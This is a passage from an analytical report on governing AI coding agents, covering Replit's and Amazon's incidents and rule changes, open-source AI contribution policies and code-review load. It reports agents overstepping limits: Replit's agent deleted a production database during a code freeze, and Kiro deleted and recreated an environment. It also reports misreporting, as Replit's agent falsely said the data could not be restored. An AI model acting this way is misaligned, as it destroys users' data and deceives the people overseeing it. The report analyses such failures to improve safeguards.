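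As with Singapore's checkpoints, neither kind of approval helps much with assigning work items, because no single assignment looks worth stopping.

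## Rules adopted after production failures at Replit and Amazon

Replit and Amazon both changed their rules after AI agents contributed to failures in production, the live systems that customers use. Replit removed its agent's permission to change live databases. Amazon added human review but disputes press reports about the scope of that review.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit lets people build and publish web applications by telling an agent what they want, often without reading the code, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the app's production database anyway. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

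The live and development versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some queries and then ran destructive commands on live data, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later generated the explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible reason even if something else led to the command. The agent's output also stated that nobody could restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

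Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post, which NDTV reproduces, that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He wrote that this "should never be possible".

### What Replit changed

Replit's main response was to give each app two databases, one for development and one for production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. For most apps, it can still read live data through a read-only copy. This restriction applies the principle of risk mitigation and protects the data even when nobody is watching the agent.

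Replit also introduced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss the work with the user, analyse the problem and propose a solution, but cannot edit code. This supports human agency because the user can understand and choose a plan before the agent changes anything. SaaStr doubts that the mode enforces a code freeze, and the doubt seems justified, since the agent can edit code again once the user returns to the normal mode.

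Replit's remaining changes concerned recovery, which corresponds to the fallback plan in the expert group's robustness requirement. Replit extended its saved checkpoints to include the state of the database and let users restore them with one click. It also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation to make it less likely to tell users that no backup exists.

Replit introduced the separation gradually. In July 2025 it applied to new apps, and developers had to move their changes into production manually, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under Replit's old system, a user who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion of Lemkin's database.

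Some users also disliked the rule. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" and asked how to undo it. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, or having the agent write a script that pushes development data into production. Both workarounds would bring back some of the original danger, though a few posts aren't enough to tell how common they are.

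### Amazon's interruption in December and outages in March

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Techzine. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays this account, which comes from four unnamed sources.

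Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the newspaper's claim about a second AWS event "entirely false". It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which is a form of human oversight.

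The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. The misconfigured role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably have hesitated before doing that to fix a fault.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the recent outages. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note and reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes.

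Business Insider then reported further measures from internal documents. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. Engineers would have to document changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more lasting automated safeguards as well.

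### Where Amazon contradicts the reports

Amazon published a second reply about the March outages. The following table compares it with what the press reported from the internal documents.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors | Only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and its cause was "unrelated to AI" |
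| Did AI-written code cause them? | Amazon says the first report suggested so; the quoted phrase is "AI-assisted", which is broader | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon adopt the sign-off rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are "false" |

Amazon's denial about AI-written code does not rule out AI-assisted changes. In the one incident that involved an AI tool, the tool wrote no code, but an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's further claim that the cause was unrelated to AI. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, which explains the size of the outage, but the bad advice still seems to be part of why the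 error occurred.

The internal documents are not a neutral record either. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of one document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI from the later version. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide the cause or the correction of a mistake.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the sign-off rule as already in force, but Amazon denies having introduced any such requirement. Both could be partly right if the additional approvals covered every change to the 335 systems, whether or not engineers had used AI, because Amazon could then truthfully deny having a rule aimed at people who use AI. This is speculation, and without the text of the rule it is safer to treat the sign-off as something the press reported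 than as a known Amazon policy.

### From measuring AI use to measuring outcomes

Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers in October 2026. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains the memo that explains the revision to staff. Senior engineers debated how much the guideline should cover AI and decided to stress impact on customers, the business and teams, because they expected any definition of good AI practice to look outdated within a year.

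The memo still urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. But it calls measures such as token usage (the amount of text a model processes) and the number of code changes deeply flawed, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity. Amazon had previously pushed adoption harder. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for AI coding tools and closely tracked progress.

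The principle behind a focus on outcomes is accountability. An engineer judged by what happens to customers cannot excuse a lost invoice by saying that an agent wrote the script. Focusing on outcomes also removes one reason to use an agent where it does not help. However, the authors concede that long-term outcomes can take time to appear and are hard to measure. A faulty billing script may go unnoticed until the end of the month. Judging engineers by outcomes gives them a reason to check the script, but someone still has to decide whether it may run.

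### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

When a coding agent acts on a database, its language model first writes a command as text. A separate program then sends the command to the database with credentials that identify the sender.

An instruction such as "do not change anything" affects only which commands the model produces. The model processes it alongside error messages, old code and hours of conversation, so it makes a destructive command less likely but cannot rule one out. A missing permission takes effect when the command reaches the database, which checks what the credentials allow and rejects the deletion, whatever led the model to produce it.

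Repeating an instruction helps less than adding independent safeguards. Lemkin's eleven warnings all went to the same model in the same project, so whatever made it disregard one could make it disregard them all. If each warning had independently stopped nine out of ten destructive commands, only one in a hundred billion would have got through. A single restriction in the database would have been more effective than repeating the warning.

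Permissions can fail too, as the December interruption shows. *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a secondhand account from Cord Cutters News, reports that Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it. These were broader than intended, so Kiro never triggered the usual sign-off by several people. This fits Amazon's description of a misconfigured role. If the account is correct, Amazon already had an approval rule, but the agent had enough access to act without approval.

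A company should therefore settle permissions before it relies on approvals. An engineer may need broad access for emergencies, but an agent that runs with her credentials has all of that access too, so the agent should have its own account with fewer rights. The company can also test that account. For example, a nightly script could use the agent's credentials to attempt a harmless write to the production database and raise an alarm if the write succeeds. An instruction is much harder to test, because an agent that follows it in a hundred trials may still ignore it in a long session with unusual errors.

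However, denying an agent write access to the database blocks careful conversions as well as reckless deletions. Somebody has to judge whether a script is good before it runs.

### What a senior approver needs

A senior engineer can review AI-assisted changes well if she has time. Suppose six colleagues each send her five a day. At fifteen minutes per change, she would spend seven and a half hours a day reviewing. If she has only one hour, each change gets two minutes, which is enough to notice a missing test but not to work out what a conversion script does to old invoices.

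This is a practical worry at Amazon. Roytburg reports that the company laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that, as a result, they had to handle more "Sev2" incidents, which require a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. Even if Amazon is right, engineers who spend time on urgent incidents have less time to review scripts.

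The approver also needs to know the particular system, and seniority is a rough substitute for that knowledge. A senior engineer who has spent ten years on product search may know less about the invoice table than the mid-level engineer who maintains it. Under the reported rule, the senior engineer could still approve a change to the table, while the mid-level engineer would need someone else's approval for her own AI-assisted work.

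"AI-assisted" is also a poor trigger for a sign-off. If 80% of developers use AI tools every week, the rule may apply to most changes, including trivial ones such as the library upgrade. It is hard to enforce because a reviewer often cannot tell whether an engineer asked an AI tool for advice. The rule could have missed the outdated-wiki incident for this reason. A rule based on which system is at risk, like the reported programme for Tier-1 systems, is easier to apply and covers mistakes that people make without AI.

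Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company's top security engineer considers having a person approve each action a broken model, because people are "not terribly consistent". This fits the evidence of approval fatigue among Claude Code users and is another reason not to require sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

### The billing script under each set of rules

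Suppose the sample company had built its billing software on Replit. The agent would add the new amount and currency columns to the development database, remove the old column and adapt the code, without touching a real invoice. When the engineer published the result, Replit would flag the removal of a column that contains data and let her test the software on a migrated copy of the production database, where she could count the invoices and compare the totals. Replit would apply the change only after she approved it.

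Replit's approach comes close to the oversight criterion proposed at the start for this task, with a trial on a copy, human approval and no write access for the agent. But the person who approves may know little about databases, because Replit also serves people who build apps without a developer. For example, a founder who sees a warning about a removed column may not know what to ask.

Splitting one column into two is also harder than adding or removing one, because someone has to convert the existing amounts. Replit warns that a user who renames a column and does not confirm the rename when publishing will lose the data. Even with a confirmed rename, the new currency column would need values for the old invoices. In another forum thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user with database experience going back to 1989 could not find a way to do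 a similar conversion under the early version of the separation.

The engineer could publish the new columns first, let the live software fill them in small batches, and remove the old column in a later release. This is safer, but the live software needs write access to the invoices, and the agent wrote that software. A fault in the code could still corrupt the amounts once the engineer publishes it. The permission restriction stops the agent from deleting the table with a sudden command, but someone still has to read the code.

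Amazon's confirmed rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", could require a colleague to review each change or only to review who gets access. A colleague who reviews each change will read the conversion script. With access review alone, he may confirm that the engineer needs write access to the billing database without ever seeing the script, and an agent working with her credentials could then run it unreviewed.

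The reported sign-off rule would apply if a mid-level engineer submitted the agent's script. A senior engineer would probably object to a script that copies the amounts and removes the old column in one step. She would be less likely to notice from reading the script that some old invoices list no currency, though a trial on a copy of the data could reveal it. If a senior engineer had asked the agent for the script herself, the rule as reported would not require anyone else's approval.

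### What is known of the results

Neither company appears to have published incident figures from before and after its changes. Amazon told The Register in February that it had "not seen compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools, and it stood by this in March. But Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon provided no data for others to analyse.

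A simple before-and-after comparison of incidents would be hard to interpret. Amazon cut staff and pushed AI adoption at around the time of the incidents. The 90-day programme reportedly combined approvals, better documentation and other safeguards, so the total number of incidents wouldn't show which of them had worked. Companies also tend to adopt new rules after an unusually bad period. Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times, and the following weeks would probably have been better even without new rules.

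Amazon could learn more by comparing the 335 systems in the programme with similar systems just outside it. It would need the number of severe incidents per thousand changes in both groups, before and during the 90 days, and whether an AI tool contributed to each incident. If the rate fell only for systems in the programme, the programme probably helped. To find out whether the approvals helped, Amazon would also have to count the faulty changes that approvers rejected and those they let through.

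The missing figures matter less for Replit because anyone with an account can test the restriction by asking the agent to delete a record from a test app's production database. If the attempt fails, that is good evidence that the restriction works for that app, although it does not cover users who have connected their live app to the development database. Replit also improved its backups and changed its database infrastructure after the incident, so even a fall in data losses would not show how much the separation contributed. The number of users who have asked Replit to restore live data since July 2025, divided by the number of published apps, would at least show whether such losses have become rarer.

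## Open-source projects that require a person to answer for AI-written code

Replit and Amazon could restrict their agents because they ran the systems the agents worked on. An open-source project cannot do this because anyone can send it a change, and the agent that wrote the change may have run on a stranger's computer. The project's maintainers, who look after the code, control only what they accept. Some large projects therefore let contributors use almost any tool, but accept a change only if a person has read it and will answer for it.

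### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, had no formal policy against nuisance contributions until LLM-assisted ones increased during 2025, according to the project's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Developers were still reviewing the policy text on 13 January 2026, when Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, reported positive feedback from the project council.

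LLVM's AI Tool Use Policy lets contributors choose their own tools but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and check all LLM-generated code and text before they request a review. They are always the author, are fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy also covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments.

LLVM's rule is less demanding than the expert group's human-in-the-loop oversight, since it lets an agent work unwatched if the contributor reads everything it wrote before requesting review. But the rule is definite enough to be an oversight criterion because it specifies what the contributor must do and when.

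LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, such as the @claude agent on GitHub. It forbids review tools from publishing comments that nobody has checked. Unsupervised agents can cause trouble in discussions as well as in code. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) describes an AI bot that apparently flamed an open-source maintainer.

One rule bars contributors from using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue". These issues are rarely urgent and exist so that newcomers can get to know the code, and nobody would learn from an agent's fix, even an excellent one. The rule protects human agency, in the sense of skill, more directly than a general warning about de-skilling does.

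LLVM justifies the policy mainly by the burden on reviewers. A maintainer might need two hours to find out that a patch an agent wrote in five minutes is wrong. LLVM calls unreviewed LLM output an "extractive contribution", an idea it borrows from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Under its "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its maintainers lose in reviewing time.

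Before LLMs, maintainers often reviewed any change they received, because sending one suggested that the person might become a long-term contributor. Sending a change is now weaker evidence of interest. Reviewing newcomers' work is also meant to teach them, and the teaching fails if they merely pass the feedback to an LLM.

### What a sign-off certifies in the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send changes as patches to mailing lists. Whoever submits a patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). By signing, they certify that they have the legal right to contribute the code, but not that the code works or that they understand it.

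The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

Reviewing the code is the easier of these duties. A competent engineer can read and test a patch, but she may have no way to tell whether the model has reproduced someone's copyrighted code, even though she signs for that too.

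The documentation also includes a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, write and test a fix, and state what it could not test. It must then leave the result to a person and never send anything itself. This protects reviewers from unverified reports, but the model can ignore the instruction, as happened with Lemkin's eleven warnings.

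### How the kernel dropped its disclosure tag

Until October 2026, kernel developers also had to disclose AI assistance. An earlier incident shows why. Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer at Nvidia, submitted a patch written entirely by an LLM without saying so. The patch slowed the kernel down, although others had reviewed and tested it. Torvalds, who created Linux, conceded that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it wasn't labeled as AI-written, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

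Levin then pushed for a written policy at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of leading kernel developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that he promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them. The resulting document, released with Linux 7.0, called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (*coding-assistants*, 2026), arguing that the product names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information.

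The shorter tag lasted only a few months. On 8 October 2026, the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). During the Linux 7.3 cycle, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. The first figure counts changes and the second counts contributors, but the gap suggests that many people did not disclose their AI use. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. By 5 November, the published documentation no longer asked for the tag. The Summit suggested that contributors use a patch's cover letter to explain how they made it.

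Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a policy has value even if some people ignore it, because it tells everyone what the project expects. He also feared that submitters would now resist when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that the kernel would not forbid tools for particular tasks and that he expects people "to understand what they are doing".

Torvalds's recent experience supports his position on tools. He used LLMs to understand a reported bug in code he found too obscure to follow, and a test program confirmed the bug and found three more. The LLMs helped him reach the understanding he asks of others. But the unlabelled patch supports Pinchart's position, because a reviewer who knows that an LLM wrote the whole patch can look for different mistakes.

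The tag may also have left out the information reviewers need. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *coding-assistants* argued that reviewers need to know what the LLM did, not merely that somebody used one. A tag that covers both a spelling correction and a new algorithm gives them little help in deciding where to look. Developers had struggled in 2025 to decide which uses to disclose. LWN reported that year that Levin asked whether code completion required disclosure. Another developer, Rostedt, suggested requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm.

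Other groups still want disclosure of AI use. LLVM expects contributors to label contributions with substantial tool-generated content, to help reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work* (2026), the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, calls disclosure a moral imperative and wants the commit log to include the AI system's name, version and role.

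### Why Gentoo and QEMU chose bans

On 14 April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted unanimously to forbid contributions created with the assistance of AI tools that process natural language. Górny (2024) announced the decision in *AI policy approved*. The ban was still on the project's wiki in November 2025.

Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives three kinds of reasons for rejecting AI-generated contributions. Generated code might violate copyright or weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims. LLMs produce plausible but meaningless content, which unfairly burdens the people who must find the mistakes. The council also objected to the AI industry's conduct, including its energy and water use and its harm to workers. Careful human review addresses only the second objection, so a contributor who met all of LLVM's conditions still could not satisfy Gentoo.

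QEMU, which emulates computers in software, also adopted a ban, mainly because it was unclear how contributors could certify the DCO for AI output. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to replace the ban with limited permission. Contributors could use AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Other uses would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

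Bonzini's limits depend largely on how easily the project could remove the code later. If a copyright problem surfaces years later, the project can throw away a test, but not core code that everything else relies on. The limits also keep the amount of review manageable. Instead of "Assisted-by", contributors would add an "AI-used-for" line that states whether AI helped with code, tests, documentation or research, which is closer to what a reviewer needs.

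Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, argued that a maintainer can reasonably take on extra review but should not be able to waive the limit alone, because the copyright risk falls on the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. Maydell's position seems the better basis for a rule, since maintainers would differ in how they judged that risk.

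Maydell was also wary of AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only a human reader can check whether documentation is right. Bonzini's proposal gives more weight to how easy documentation is to undo than to how hard it is to verify.

### The library upgrade under three policies

The table shows what each policy would require if the sample company's billing software were an open-source project and an outside engineer wanted to contribute the date library upgrade.

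| | LLVM | Linux kernel | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write the change | A person or an agent | A person or an agent | A person without AI assistance |
| What the engineer must do before submitting | Read and review everything the agent wrote | Review it, check the licences and sign off | Write the change herself |
| Whether the agent may submit it alone | No, unless the project grants an exception | No, because it cannot sign off | No |
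| Disclosure | A label if much of the content is generated | No tag, though the cover letter may explain | Not applicable, since AI assistance is forbidden |

Under LLVM's policy, a new version number and a few adjusted lines might not be substantial enough to need a label. The engineer would still need to explain why a call had changed, for example because the new version handles time zones differently. LLVM has also granted one exception for a similar task, allowing a bot to use LLMs and a dependency checker to maintain the files for Bazel, a tool that builds software. A project with hundreds of small upgrades could discuss and approve such a bot for a limited set of files. Ronanki's matrix has no comparable way to exempt routine work.

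The kernel's rules add a licence check, which is easy to forget because a library can change its licence between versions. The engineer would be responsible for noticing such a change.

Under Gentoo's ban, the engineer could not let an agent adjust five lines, which a reviewer could check in a minute, but Gentoo allows packages of software whose own developers used AI. The new version of the library might therefore contain thousands of AI-written lines. This is consistent, since the ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, and excluding such software would leave a distribution with less and less to package. But the ban is little help in estimating how much AI-written code reaches users.

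### How a maintainer could tell

A maintainer cannot tell whether a contributor has read the patch they submitted. LLVM's main test is whether the contributor can answer questions about it, but they can paste each question into an LLM and send back the reply. A maintainer could ask for a video call, which would be harder to fake but would take more of the time the policy is supposed to save.

Evidence about the code itself is often more useful than evidence that the contributor understands it. One good example LLVM cites is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. The Linux kernel project asks for a small program that triggers the bug. Either can show that a change is valuable even if the contributor understands little of it. But if the code breaks a year later, the project may still need someone who can explain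 it.

Disclosure depends on honesty, because people can deny using an LLM and even obvious signs are not proof, as participants in *coding-assistants* acknowledged. Gentoo's ban has the same problem and may mainly deter honest contributors. QEMU's old policy let maintainers decline a patch if they merely suspected AI use. This made the ban easier to apply, but people who had written every line themselves could also have their patches declined.

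LLVM's sanctions do not require proof, only a maintainer's judgment about whether a contribution is worth their time. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify its value. If the contribution does not improve, maintainers can label it "extractive" and ask moderators to lock the conversation. LLVM admits that nobody can judge objectively whether a contribution is worth the time, so a tired maintainer may turn away a good newcomer. The kernel's document lists no formal penalties, though maintainers may ignore unverified bug reports. Torvalds has advised giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools.

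These sanctions provide weak accountability. A regular contributor has a reputation to lose, but someone unknown to the project can stop answering email once the patch is merged, leaving the maintainers who accepted it to repair it.

### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Researchers have used AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents, to study what agents contribute. Many use a curated subset, described in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars each.

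*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. The paper also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that pull requests created with Claude Code were merged less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. Their comparison is better evidence that the agent made a difference, although authors may give agents different tasks.

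The acceptance rates themselves vary with the selection:

- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merges among 11,048 closed pull requests (61%) in repositories with at least 500 stars.
- *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 68% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests were accepted, but included only those that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.
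- *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at proposed fixes, left out OpenAI's Codex, and found that 46% had been rejected.

Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a hand-checked sample in which the main reasons were that reviewers had abandoned the pull request, that it duplicated other work, or that the build or tests failed. Reviewers who abandon a pull request may have run out of time.

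*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' merged pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month it studied. The agents' changes may have been easier, or people may have approved them with little scrutiny. The share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% early in the period to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for people's.

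A pull request can be reviewed without a person reading the code, because bots also do reviews, and they review agents' pull requests more often than they review people's. Of the 11,048 pull requests in the sample, 1,249 had no human comment. Someone may still have read those changes before merging or closing them without commenting.

These acceptance rates can't show whether pull requests that meet LLVM's condition do better than those that don't. They don't indicate whether the contributor had read the code before submitting it, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not distinguish agents that acted on their own from agents that a person invoked.

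### What happened under the policies

The GitHub figures describe agents' contributions and do not measure the effect of a policy. For example, most of the fall in unreviewed pull requests came before LLVM adopted its rule, and teams may have started to review agents more closely for many reasons. Researchers could estimate the effect of LLVM's policy by comparing how reviewer hours per merged change shifted after January 2026 at LLVM and at a similar project without such a rule. Counting "extractive" labels would show how often maintainers used the policy, but not how many poor contributions it deterred.

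The clearest evidence on compliance comes from the kernel. Only about 10% of changes were tagged, so reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. This counts against an unenforced disclosure rule, but it does not show whether people ignored the duty to review their own patches.

The kernel's rules have not kept reviewers' workload manageable either. Lorenzo Stoakes, who has contributed to the kernel since 2014, stopped reviewing memory management, core and Rust code outside the parts he maintains, according to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026). He said there were too many AI-assisted patches for him to review properly, and divided the incoming work among four others. A sign-off takes seconds to add, and requiring one does not limit how many patches a person can send, though the load might have been worse without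 the policy.

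## Code review when agents multiply the output

Unlike kernel reviewers, a company can control how many patches arrive, and some managers have ordered an increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer emailed its engineers in June 2025. The email asked them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

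### A company that doubled its pull requests

The company, which remains anonymous, has several hundred engineers and does not limit their use of AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and knew the month in which each developer started using an AI coding tool. This let them use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a developer's output after that month with the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time.

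Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level, starting with a jump of about 12% and growing with use. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, so the exact size is uncertain. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

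The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having AI tools review more of the code.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
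| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

Review also took longer. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

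The study covers one enthusiastic company, but others also seem to be reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines over time, on code with and without traceable AI use. The rate of human review was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

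### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because engineers would probably have reverted more code if the AI reviewers had let through a lot that broke immediately.

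The rate is a much weaker measure of faults that take time to appear. Engineers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. If a billing script rounds yen amounts incorrectly, for example, an engineer who discovers this weeks later would probably correct the script instead of reverting it.

Corrections did become more common. Developers' bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times the earlier number, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They did find that after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature, but they could not link a fix to the code it repaired.

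The number of reverts can also rise while the revert rate stays flat. If engineers revert one change in fifty, a team that merges 50 changes a week has one revert, and a team that merges 100 has two. Customers experience the second failure even though the rate is the same. The measure also doesn't link each revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether engineers revert AI-written code more often.

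The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer raises it. The company would learn more by tracing each production incident to the change that caused it and recording whether a person had commented on that change.

### How many hours careful review would take

As an illustration, suppose a team has ten engineers, each with three hours a week for reviewing. Each engineer produces five changes a week before adopting agents and ten after, which is close to the averages at the company above. Assume that a careful review takes thirty minutes. The last column also assumes that review time grows in proportion to the size of a change, using the increase from 35 to 61 lines.

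| | Before | Output doubles | Output doubles and changes grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Minutes per careful review | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| Hours needed | 25 | 50 | 87 |
| Hours available | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The team goes from having five spare hours to being at least twenty hours short. If the available hours stay the same, it has three options.

A review team can spend less time on each change. If it has 30 hours for 100 changes, each one gets 18 minutes. This strains human agency and oversight, because reviewers may no longer understand what they approve and are more likely to use the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues described.

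The team could instead give 60 of the changes the full half-hour each and merge the other 40 unread. This makes accountability harder, since someone has to answer for those 40 without having seen them. Technical robustness also matters more, because the expert group expects more testing where people exercise less oversight.

The last option is to produce less. A limit of 60 changes a week would preserve careful review and still leave the team with a fifth more output than before. But it gives up most of the gain, and it can weaken robustness and safety in a different way if a library upgrade that fixes a security flaw has to wait in the queue.

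The company in the study combined the first two. It could also have added reviewing time. In the example, two more hours per engineer would cover the doubled output if the changes stayed the same size, and engineers who write less code by hand may have those hours. A target for merged pull requests discourages extra reviewing, because an hour spent on a colleague's change doesn't raise the reviewer's own count. Amazon's reported sign-off rule would have made the shortage worse by adding reviews that only senior engineers could do.

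### Layers of supervision

Much of what a reviewer checks does not require a person. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) draws on interviews with five software practitioners about how they supervise AI-assisted work. It describes three layers that share the task of review.

The first, preventive layer consists of specifications, plans and instruction files that guide the agent before it writes code. One architect estimated that his team spent two thirds of its time refining specifications, because vague input led to poor code and the model did not flag vague input as an experienced engineer would.

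The second layer is executable checks, such as tests and linters (programs that search code for rule violations). Two interviewees had their build system reject code that broke a linter rule. One said that any relevant rule "must be enforced through linting". An executable check examines the code whether or not the agent followed its instructions. Teams often use both an instruction and a check for the same rule. For the billing database, an instruction could tell the agent never to remove a column in the same release that replaces it, and a linter could reject any script that does so.

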